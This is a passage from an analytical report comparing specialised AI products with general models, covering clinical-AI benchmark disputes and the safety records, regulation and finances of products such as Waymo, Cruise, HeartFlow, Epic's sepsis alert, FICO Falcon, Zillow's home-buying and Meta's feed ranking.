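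OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing in-house product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that the team stood by the results and had disclosed their relevant interests as the rules required. The researchers suggested that hospitals build language models from their own data and use general ones for less sensitive work, rather than rely on general models alone.

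Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati questioned the conclusion in a reply in the same journal, *Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison*. Their objection, as Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, was that the benchmarks covered a narrow range. OpenEvidence made more specific complaints. In one example from Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, its answer lost 20% on HealthBench for lacking a particular email header.

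These objections seriously weaken the first two tests. They matter less for the 100 real questions, which two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, told Spichak were the most compelling part. But Ghassemi thought the general models' fluency would have led raters to score them higher even on those questions.

OpenEvidence also announced a perfect score on the medical licensing exam in 2025, and in September 2026 it reported that its new Darwin model had answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly. According to company figures in TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Claude Fable 5 got about two wrong and GPT-5.6 Sol about six. These scores are now too close to rank the models.

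### A specialised tool ahead with specialist doctors

Later in June 2026, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They tested OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in a single week, lightly reworded to remove identifying details, and another 187 from HealthBench.

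For each question, a doctor in the relevant specialty compared answers from two systems without knowing which system had written which answer. In all, 149 doctors in 36 US states made 1,156 comparisons on the OpenEvidence questions. For each of five qualities, they could rate one answer somewhat or much better than the other, or rate the two about equal.

The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system wins minus the percentage it loses. If it wins 45 out of 100, loses 20 and ties 35, its win difference is 25 points. The table gives the results for doctors who saw the answers without citations.

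| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Usefulness for care | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence's leads are all very unlikely to be due to chance, but many of its wins were modest. If only "much better" counts as a win, its lead falls from 24.7 points to 9.6 for accuracy and from 29.6 to 19.9 for usefulness.

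Answer length affected the ratings. Claude's win difference for accuracy was +7 points when its answer was the longer of the two and −21 points when it was shorter. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer 83% of the time, which probably explains much of its poor result. OpenEvidence still led by 17 points when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its win.

Half of the ratings took about two minutes or less. A specialist can judge a lot in that time, but may miss an error that can only be found by checking a reference. The accuracy ratings therefore measure how accurate an answer seemed to a well-qualified reader.

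None of the researchers works for OpenEvidence, and the one who ran the statistics did not know which system was which. However, the company helped to plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. It began emailing them four days after the NYU study appeared, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 it contacted finished the survey. Doctors who already had OpenEvidence accounts gave OpenEvidence a 34-point lead for accuracy, compared with 23 points among the others. One of the researchers, Anupam Jena, was also corresponding author of a study of how clinicians use OpenEvidence, whose other authors included three company employees, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*.

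### Why the results differ

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked above OpenEvidence in one study and below it in the other, so newer general models cannot explain the reversal. OpenEvidence may have changed between the tests, and the two teams accessed it differently. The NYU team used its website, as Monnerat points out in *Frontier AI Takes the Lead in Clinical Benchmarking, but Real-World Questions Persist*, while Feng and colleagues used a direct software connection to avoid cut-off or badly formatted answers.

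The source of the questions probably mattered too. Each type of system did better on questions that doctors had chosen to ask that type of system. The NYU team's real questions came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, and Feng and colleagues' came from OpenEvidence. Doctors may take different problems to each. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but takes a tricky case to a general model.

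This cannot be the whole explanation, because both studies used HealthBench. OpenEvidence lost on it by 14 to 25 points in the NYU study but won on it in the other, though with a lead for accuracy of 14 points instead of 25. The two studies used different samples and different grading methods. One counted points on a prepared list, and the other asked doctors which answer they preferred. A good answer can lose points for leaving out something the list's writer expected, and doctors comparing answers directly can prefer one because it looks thorough.

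Bias in AI graders is a less convincing explanation after a test by Feng and colleagues, who had the three general models repeat the doctors' comparisons. The models generally agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best, although GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers and the models' rankings often differed from the doctors'.

The studies also measured different things. OpenEvidence's largest lead was in source quality, and the NYU study didn't assess citations. A doctor who has to justify a treatment may care more about a reference to the right trial than about a slightly better explanation. OpenEvidence's win is therefore good evidence that a bounded product can serve its own users better than a general model with ordinary instructions, but much weaker evidence that it has more medical knowledge.

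### Other medical tests

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected new cases from online medical communities every week to keep models from relying on memorised answers. It turned verified doctors' replies into lists of what a good answer should include and which mistakes it should avoid. Of 38 models tested on 2,756 cases, 32 did worse on cases dated after their training data ended.

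GPT-5.2, a general model, came first with 39.2%. The best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%, ahead of the general Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3%. MedGemma 27B, a smaller medical model, scored 5.9%, about level with the general Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that medical training lets a small model keep up with bigger ones. But the benefit is unreliable, since the general Qwen3-14B, about half MedGemma's size, scored 15.4%.

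The grader was an older OpenAI model, which may have helped the OpenAI models that took the top two places. Its scores for whole cases correlated only moderately with doctors' scores (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement).

One LiveMedBench experiment bears on what a clinical tool adds to its underlying model, though it tested models rather than finished products. On cases from January 2026, letting the models search medical literature raised Qwen3-14B's score from 8.7% to 15.5%, but GPT-5.2's only from 36.8% to 37.2%. If much of a clinical tool's benefit comes from search, that benefit may shrink as the underlying model improves.

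Zhao and colleagues found the reverse order when they used 1,536 questions in Chinese. Of ten systems, two medical ones came first and second, Baichuan-M4 with 56% of the available points and OpenEvidence with 45%. Kimi-K3, a general system, was only 0.3 points behind OpenEvidence.

OpenEvidence's rank varied widely with the kind of question. It came seventh when a case stated the problem and supplied only the relevant facts, but first when the system had to find the problem in a full laboratory report. All ten systems answered at least 311 of 319 questions about medical guidelines correctly, so they differed little in their knowledge of the guidelines. Many points depended on naming a supporting source, which the instructions hadn't asked for, and this favours products designed to cite evidence.

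Tests in single specialties also gave mixed results. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, blinded raters at several hospitals preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device. *Battle of the Bots* tested 15 tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot, a general system, scored highest, and two other general systems were close behind. *GastroGPT* introduced a model customised for digestive diseases and reports that experts gave the model 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, compared with 5.6 to 7.8 for general models.

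Studies can't settle whether narrow models are better than general ones while nobody outside the companies knows what the products contain, though better studies may eventually show which product performs better at a given time. OpenEvidence is itself a language-model product. Spichak describes it as a model trained on medical literature, and its newer versions differ mainly in how much they search. One answers in under five seconds, and another takes about five minutes to write a report. The company has not published the product's architecture, training methods or base model, so it might have trained a medical model from the start or adapted a general one. If it adapted a general one, OpenEvidence's success would be evidence for bounded products but not for narrow models.

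### Outside medicine

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a general model overtook a specially prepared one within months. OpenAI gave the specialised model, o1-ioi, extra training in programming and hand-made strategies for choosing which solutions to submit. It finished around the middle of the field at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI's later o3 model reached a gold-medal score on the same contest without those strategies.

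Something similar had happened in finance. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights, on a mixture of general text and its large financial archive. Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* that GPT-4 answered 76% of one set of questions about company reports correctly, against 43% for BloombergGPT. Systems trained only to pick out names in financial documents still beat GPT-4 at that task, much as the disease-name system had in medicine.

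Hurricane forecasting is the clearest success for a dedicated model. Michael Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, in the 2026 season up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, with errors up to 30% smaller at five days. It only matched the official forecasts on storm strength. The comparison was with forecasters, not general language models, so it shows how good a narrow system can be, but not that a general one would do worse.

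In protein design, general models now do work that specialised biology models used to do, but they still use some of those models as tools. OpenAI (2026) reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. UA.News reported that about 11% of the designs bound.

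General agents are also improving quickly at work that no single specialised product covers. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects and are scored on how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index compares agents with people, so it doesn't show whether an agent beats software built for one of these jobs. But at this rate of improvement, a specialised product's lead over last year's general models is weak evidence that it will outperform next year's.

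Data is one of three differences between these fields that help to explain the results. Programming problems and company reports are text, and general models already learn from a lot of text. A hurricane model, however, needs atmospheric measurements, and the small clinical models of 2023 had hospital notes. Private data isn't enough by itself, though. Bloomberg had plenty, but answering questions about a company report depended more on reasoning than on Bloomberg's archive.

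A smaller model also costs less to run. The computing a model needs per word grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights, so the clinical model, with 345 million weights, needs about a three-hundredth as much as a comparable model with 100 billion. For a hospital that processes all its past notes, the small model might be the better choice even if it were slightly less accurate. Accuracy tests don't measure this saving or the economies of scope that favour general models.

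The third is whether anyone can measure error objectively. A storm forecast can be checked against where the storm went, and a program can be checked by running tests. A clear measure lets developers train a narrow system precisely, but it helps the makers of general models just as much, as programming shows. It mainly benefits buyers, who can see which system is better. Most medical advice has no such measure, which is a large part of why studies of medical AI disagree.

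### Accuracy is only one part of safety

Even a perfect comparison of accuracy would measure only part of product safety, and it would not measure misuse safety or control safety at all. An answer can be correct in every sentence and still harm a patient by leaving something out. For example, accurate advice about treating heartburn could be dangerous if it didn't mention that the same pain may come from the heart.

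*First, do NOHARM* (2025) measured this kind of failure in 1,100 tasks based on consultations between general doctors and specialists. Experts had rated how harmful or helpful each of 4,249 possible actions would be. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The four specialised clinical tools did better than the general models, but combining several AI agents improved the general models' results. A narrow product may therefore be safer than a single general model but no safer than a well-designed system that combines several models.

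Harm also depends on what people do with the advice. Kucharski describes a study of almost 1,500 patient visits at Kenyan clinics that used an AI tool to support decisions. The tool's recommendations agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time. Clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for changing their notes. When they did act on one, they were more likely to adopt a harmful suggestion than a beneficial one.

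## Bounded products in use: safety records and accounts compared

Records of products in use can show what happens once a product reaches customers, which a test on fixed questions cannot. Customers may ignore good advice and follow bad, as the Kenyan clinicians did. However, successful companies get most of the attention, and failed ones soon stop publishing figures, so a list of today's best-known bounded products would make the business look safer and more profitable than it is. Comparing successes with failures in the same field corrects some of this bias. Four things matter about each product: what keeps it to its purpose, how safe it is and who measured that, whether it makes an operating profit, and whether safety helped or hurt its sales.

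### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. They do one job, and only in places and on types of road for which the company has prepared its software and obtained permission. Each car acts on its own within those limits, so it is a bounded agent.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

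| Result of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row is based on three Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58. A count as small as three can vary a lot by chance. If the human rate is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes is roughly 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, of which Waymo had about 180, the interval is narrower, about 79% to 85%.

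The size of the reduction depends more on the choice of comparison than on chance. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. The human group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober professional would be a tougher standard, but nobody publishes the data for that comparison.

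The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The researchers excluded incidents that an ordinary driver would not have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Its rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven little. The size of the advantage in any one city is therefore uncertain.

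Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with people driving the newest cars. The insurer Swiss Re conducted the study with Waymo, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

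Waymo avoids some kinds of crash much better than others. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. For rear-end collisions, the figures were 88 and 169. A car can wait for an intersection to clear, but it can do much less to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo's comparison does not cover freeways, where its cars have recently had serious trouble. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars to correct this, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. After freeway rides resumed in July, three cars entered a closed construction zone south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor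 Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard", and the company halted freeway rides in its other markets too.

An earlier repair, a late 2025 software update to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, also seems not to have fully worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations federal investigators are now examining came after the company said it had updated every car. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. In the same year, its cars drove into flooded streets. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes another recall to improve how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic.

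Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the freeway construction zones, so those incidents add nothing to its injury rates. The low rates are still good evidence that riding in these cars on city streets is safer than average driving, but weak evidence about rare situations that could kill several people at once. Waymo did not foresee every situation even for a system with one job, and it twice found that its correction had not worked. Growth also matters to the public, because total crashes can rise even as the rate per mile falls. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, though an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) shows the company's rate per mile falling.

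Waymo is growing quickly but does not appear to make an operating profit. It provided 15 million rides in 2025, and by October 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 metropolitan areas, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. Its own profit or loss is not public. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists it in a segment called Other Bets, along with an internet provider, a drone company and several health businesses.

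Alphabet reported that this segment had revenue of $1.54 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $7.5 billion. The loss included a $2.1 billion charge for Waymo employees' pay, based on the company's estimated value. Without that charge, the segment would still have lost about $3.50 for every dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million. Investors had valued Waymo at $126 billion that February (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

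Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), had a similarly limited product and for a while a larger fleet in San Francisco. By August 2023, California had given it permission to run around 300 cars there, while Waymo was using about 100 (Michigan Public, 2023). On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. Cruise later explained that the software had classified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled forward with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at 7 miles per hour (Mission Local, 2023).

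The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It found the cars unsafe and alleged that the company had "misrepresented" safety information, according to KQED. Cruise then grounded its whole driverless fleet. *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reported that a law firm hired by Cruise described an adversarial attitude towards regulators among the company's executives, and that GM blamed poor leadership.

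The penalties for false or incomplete reports were small. Humanoid Liability, a website on robot accidents, lists a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million penalty from the federal safety regulator, along with a $1 billion cut in GM's yearly funding for the robotaxi business. GM had spent more than $10 billion on the business by December 2024, when it stopped funding it, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

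Nobody has established that Cruise crashed more often per mile than Waymo, so the crash data do not show that Waymo survived because it was safer. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 89 involving Waymo cars, but Cruise had not published the driverless mileage needed to turn its total into a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, which does not measure how often crashes happen. Cruise had also lost $561 million in the first quarter of 2023, months before the accident, and Waymo's owner could afford to keep losing money for longer.

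Safety lapses clearly hurt sales in this field, partly because a company can lose its permission to operate. Cruise lost the right to sell rides in its main market after a single injury and a dispute over how honestly it had reported it. The freeway ban now threatens Waymo's sales on a smaller scale, because trips that avoid freeways can take longer and cost more than the same trip with Uber or Lyft, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out. It is much harder to tell from these two companies whether extra safety attracts passengers.

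### Medical products that read images

HeartFlow, an American company, sells an analysis of blood flow to the heart. A hospital sends it a CT scan, and software maps the patient's coronary arteries and calculates how well blood passes through each narrowing. Trained staff check the map before the result goes back to a doctor. The product takes one kind of image and returns one kind of answer, so its limits are built into the system.

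The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised HeartFlow's analysis of CT scans in 2014. In the NXT trial, published that year by Nørgaard and colleagues, researchers compared the analysis with direct measurements inside the arteries of 254 patients. It identified 86% of the patients whose blood flow was restricted and correctly cleared 79% of the rest. Doctors who used only the CT scan identified 94% but correctly cleared just 34%. HeartFlow's analysis therefore raised far fewer false alarms but missed somewhat more patients with restricted flow.

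Avoiding false alarms matters because the next step is an invasive test in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries. In the PLATFORM study, Douglas and colleagues (2015) followed patients whose doctors had planned that test. Under usual care, the test found no serious blockage in 73% of patients. When doctors ordered HeartFlow's analysis first, the figure was 12%, and they cancelled 61% of the planned tests. The study enrolled the two groups one after the other instead of assigning patients at random, and HeartFlow paid for it, so the true benefit may be smaller.

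Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, pays hospitals roughly $1,000 for each HeartFlow analysis. The company's revenue grew 44% in 2024, to $125.8 million, but it made a net loss of $96.4 million. Evidence of safety and benefit helped sales, since insurers would have been very unlikely to pay that much without it. But it had not yet made the company profitable, partly because of spending on trials, sales staff and human checks.

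Software that screens for diabetic eye disease has more autonomy. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina and decides whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected 87.2% of cases that needed referral and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Both figures exceeded targets the researchers had agreed with the FDA beforehand. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in the result, including Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes the software.

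The FDA authorised the system in 2018, the first time it had allowed an AI product to make a diagnosis by itself. Medicare later set a national price of around $45 for this type of exam. The maker, Digital Diagnostics, is private and publishes no accounts, so it is unknown whether the company makes an operating profit.

This product also shows that a tool's safety depends on what would have happened without it. Many people with diabetes never get an eye exam. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI exam during their normal clinic visit or a referral elsewhere. Everyone in the first group completed an exam, compared with 22% of the second. A system that misses one case in eight will still find more disease than a specialist whom most patients never visit.

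### A sepsis alert and a therapy app

Epic, which supplies medical-records software to a large share of American hospitals, added a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's only task was to calculate a risk score from a patient's record every few minutes. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. With the alert threshold set within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

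The retinal product looks far better when both products are compared at the same proportion of sick patients. The first row below applies the retinal product's trial results to the proportion of patients who had sepsis in Michigan.

| For 1,000 patients, 66 of them with the condition | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal screening | 58 | 8 | 87 |
| Sepsis alert | 22 | 44 | 159 |

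Detecting retinal damage is easier than predicting sepsis because the damage is already visible in a photograph, while a sepsis alert has to catch an illness that is still developing. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model's scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill came from records that doctors create once they already suspect an infection.

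In response to the Michigan study, Epic said that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. In 2022 it released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Epic is a profitable private company, but it does not report how much it earns from the model.

Poor accuracy probably lost Epic few sales, because the alert came with a records system that hospitals had bought for other reasons. The hospitals also had no independent results to consult when they switched it on. The evidence for TREWS, an alert from Johns Hopkins University, is more encouraging. In *Nature Medicine*, Adams and colleagues (2022) reported that the in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Clinicians who responded promptly may also have given better care in other ways, so the alert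 may account for only part of the difference.

Pear Therapeutics had the opposite problem to Epic's. Its app reSET delivered a 12-week course of therapy for addiction to drugs other than opioids. The app contained little AI, so it is a better test of the market for cleared medical software than of AI. In the trial that supported its 2017 FDA authorisation, 40.3% of patients who used the app alongside shortened counselling stayed abstinent, compared with 17.6% of those given standard counselling alone.

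Doctors wrote tens of thousands of prescriptions for Pear's apps, but many insurers would not pay for them. The company had revenue of about $12.7 million in 2022, lost several times that amount, and went bankrupt in April 2023. Its products and patents sold for about $6 million. Pear had done what advocates of safe, bounded products recommend, and regulators had agreed that its product worked. But patients used the apps, while most of the money had to come from insurers, who decided for themselves what was worth buying.

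### Card fraud and house prices

Fraud scoring is the strongest example of a bounded product that has paid for itself over many years. FICO, the American company best known for credit scores, sells a fraud scorer called Falcon. HNC Software launched Falcon in 1992, and FICO bought HNC in 2002. Falcon scores each payment within a fraction of a second, and each bank chooses the score above which it blocks a payment. Banks that use Falcon contribute records of past payments, which gives FICO data that the maker of a general model would struggle to obtain.

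FICO reported revenue of about $2.0 billion for the year to September 2025 and an operating profit of more than $900 million. Most of that profit came from credit scores, which are also a bounded product. Falcon belongs to the software business, which also makes an operating profit, but FICO does not report a separate figure for Falcon. Accuracy alone does not explain the profit from credit scores, because American mortgage lenders had little choice for decades about whose score to use.

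Apart from missed fraud, the main harm from a fraud scorer is the false decline, when a bank blocks an honest customer's payment. Javelin Strategy & Research estimated in *Future Proofing Card Authorization* (2015) that Americans had about $118 billion of payments wrongly declined in a year, compared with $9 billion of card fraud. Nearly four in ten of the people affected said they stopped using the card, which gives banks a reason to care about this error. The survey is old, and the $118 billion greatly overstates the sales that shops lost, since many of those customers presumably paid another way.

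Suppose that 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent. With a strict setting, a bank's scorer blocks 900 of the frauds and 5,000 honest payments. With a looser setting, it blocks 800 frauds and 2,000 honest payments. If each missed fraud costs the bank $200 and each false decline costs it $20 in fees and lost business, the strict setting costs $120,000 and the looser one $80,000. The bank chooses the looser setting to save money, which lets another 100 frauds through. With a given scorer, protection against fraud conflicts with convenience, and the bank picks the mix that costs it least.

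A more accurate fraud detector can be both safer and more profitable. In *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction*, Wedge and colleagues (2018) gave a model many more details about each cardholder's habits and tested it on 1.85 million payments from a large bank. It produced 54% fewer false alarms than the bank's existing system. Safety here means fewer mistakes, which are a large part of what a bank is paying for.

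Zillow, an American property website, also had a narrow model, the "Zestimate", which predicts what a home would sell for. On the website, the estimate is a tool that people can ignore, and the site makes its money from advertising and services for estate agents. In 2018 Zillow began buying homes to repair and resell. In 2021 it started using the Zestimate as its opening cash offer on some of them, so it was committing to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars based on the estimate.

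Suppose a company makes offers on 100 homes, each worth $300,000. Its estimates are right on average, but half are $15,000 too high and half are $15,000 too low. Only the owners who get high offers accept, so the company buys 50 homes and loses $15,000 on each, before any repairs. An average error of zero therefore doesn't protect a company when the other side can choose which offers to accept.

Zillow closed its home-buying programme in November 2021, after writing down its homes by $304 million in a single quarter. It cut about a quarter of its staff, and the home-buying segment lost $881 million that year. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". *The Wall Street Journal* reported that managers had also raised offers above what the model suggested to buy more homes, so the forecasts were only part of the cause.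 Opendoor, a larger rival, stayed in the business but made a net loss every year through 2024.

Zillow's shareholders and employees bore most of the damage, while many sellers got a good price. The company's losses were large and immediate, and it ended its home-buying programme within months of the worst errors.

### Narrow, profitable and accused of harm

A system that ranks social media posts has one purpose. It predicts which posts a user will click on, watch or reply to, and puts those first. It doesn't send email or write code, and it has no evident way to resist being switched off. Such a system is also the core of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram and one of the most profitable businesses in the world. Meta made an operating profit of $69.4 billion in 2024 on revenue of $164.5 billion, nearly all from advertising. Alphabet took in $40.4 billion from advertising on YouTube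 in 2025, though it does not publish YouTube's profit.

In October 2023, 33 American states jointly sued Meta, alleging that it had designed its products to keep children using them and had misled the public about the dangers. Such lawsuits are accusations, and the effect of ranking is hard to separate from that of social media in general, although two experiments come closer to doing so.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts Twitter's ranking showed people with those they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking showed more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents. It worked by the measure that matters to advertisers, but users said they did not prefer the political posts it chose for them.

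Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. The change did not measurably alter their political attitudes, which is evidence against the strongest claims of harm from feed algorithms. It reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, so the simpler feed was not clearly safer. Users also spent much less time on the platforms, which would have reduced Meta's advertising income.

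Meta's ranking system is a counterexample to the general claim that narrow systems are safe products. The problem lies in its purpose, which is to produce clicks. The system stays within that purpose, but its narrow scope doesn't make clicks a good measure of what people want. Meta earns more as the system gets better at producing clicks, because advertisers pay for attention whether or not the user is better off.

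### How rules make safety a condition of sale

A company may sell a safe product because customers want it or because the law requires it. In California, a robotaxi company needs permits from the DMV and approval from the state's utilities regulator to carry passengers. The DMV's rules require a manufacturer applying for a deployment permit to certify at least 50,000 miles of testing in the conditions where it plans to operate.

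That requirement screens out systems that are plainly not ready, but 50,000 miles is far too little to prove that a car is safer than a person. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, so a system twice as dangerous would probably complete the test distance without one. The power to withdraw a permit later is therefore at least as important as the test, and it has affected both Cruise and Waymo. Since July 2026, police have also been able to send driverless-car companies a notice when a car breaks a traffic law, as KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* explains.

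Waymo had to wait more than six months for permission to expand. It submitted an updated passenger safety plan on 28 January 2026 so that it could serve more of California and use a new type of vehicle, and the utilities regulator, CPUC (2026), approved the plan on 14 August. In Leike's terms, this delay is an alignment tax. But the permit rules also give Waymo some protection from competition by keeping rivals out. According to a California State Assembly paper, it is the only autonomous-vehicle company with a deployment permit.

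FDA clearance works in a similar way for medical devices, but the amount of proof required differs greatly. A new type of device, such as the retinal screener, needs evidence of its own. Later products can usually get clearance by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial. Some software that advises doctors needs no clearance if the doctors can check its reasoning themselves. Epic sold its sepsis alert without clearance, and the FDA first indicated in guidance published in 2022 that it regards alerts for such urgent conditions as devices.

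Regulators clear a product for a stated use, which gives bounded products an advantage in regulated fields, whether or not they run on a general model. But clearance does not oblige anyone to pay for the product, as Pear discovered.

Liability takes effect after harm occurs rather than before a product is sold. US law caps a credit-card holder's loss from an unauthorised payment at $50, so banks and shops bear most of the loss. Without that rule, banks would have much less reason to buy Falcon. Digital Diagnostics itself accepts liability for its system's diagnoses, which removes one of a clinic's reasons to refuse an autonomous product. By contrast, Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects social media companies from most claims over what their users post, though courts are still working out how far it protects the way the companies rank those posts.

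### The limits of comparing cases

Comparing a success with a failure can still mislead, because the successes are themselves unusual. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) searched billions of American insurance records for medical AI. The FDA had authorised more than 500 such devices by then, but only two uses had passed 10,000 claims: assessing coronary artery disease, where HeartFlow is the main product, and screening for diabetic eye disease. Hospitals can use other devices without billing for them separately, so the true number in regular use is higher. Still, HeartFlow and the retinal screener are among the most billed devices, and HeartFlow was still losing money, while the screener's maker has never published accounts.

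The companies in each pair also differ in ways other than safety. Waymo had a richer owner than Cruise, Epic had a captive market that Pear lacked, and Zillow was buying houses while FICO was selling software. Any of these differences could explain why one business lasted and the other closed. The products cannot be ranked by safety either, because crashes per mile, missed cases of sepsis and time lost to an addictive feed have no common scale.

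Profitability is also hard to judge because the published figures usually cover a larger business, not the product alone. Falcon's profit is included in the results of FICO's software business, Waymo's loss is included in Other Bets, and the sepsis alert's earnings, if any, are part of a private company's accounts. The FICO case is good evidence that a bounded product can earn a steady profit, but none of the cases here shows how often that happens.

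Following one product through a change in safety while everything else stayed the same would be more informative. California's freeway ban comes fairly close to this. If Waymo published weekly figures for each city, researchers could compare its rides in the cities that lost freeway trips with its rides in cities that never had them.

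## Where the money goes: spending, revenue and share prices

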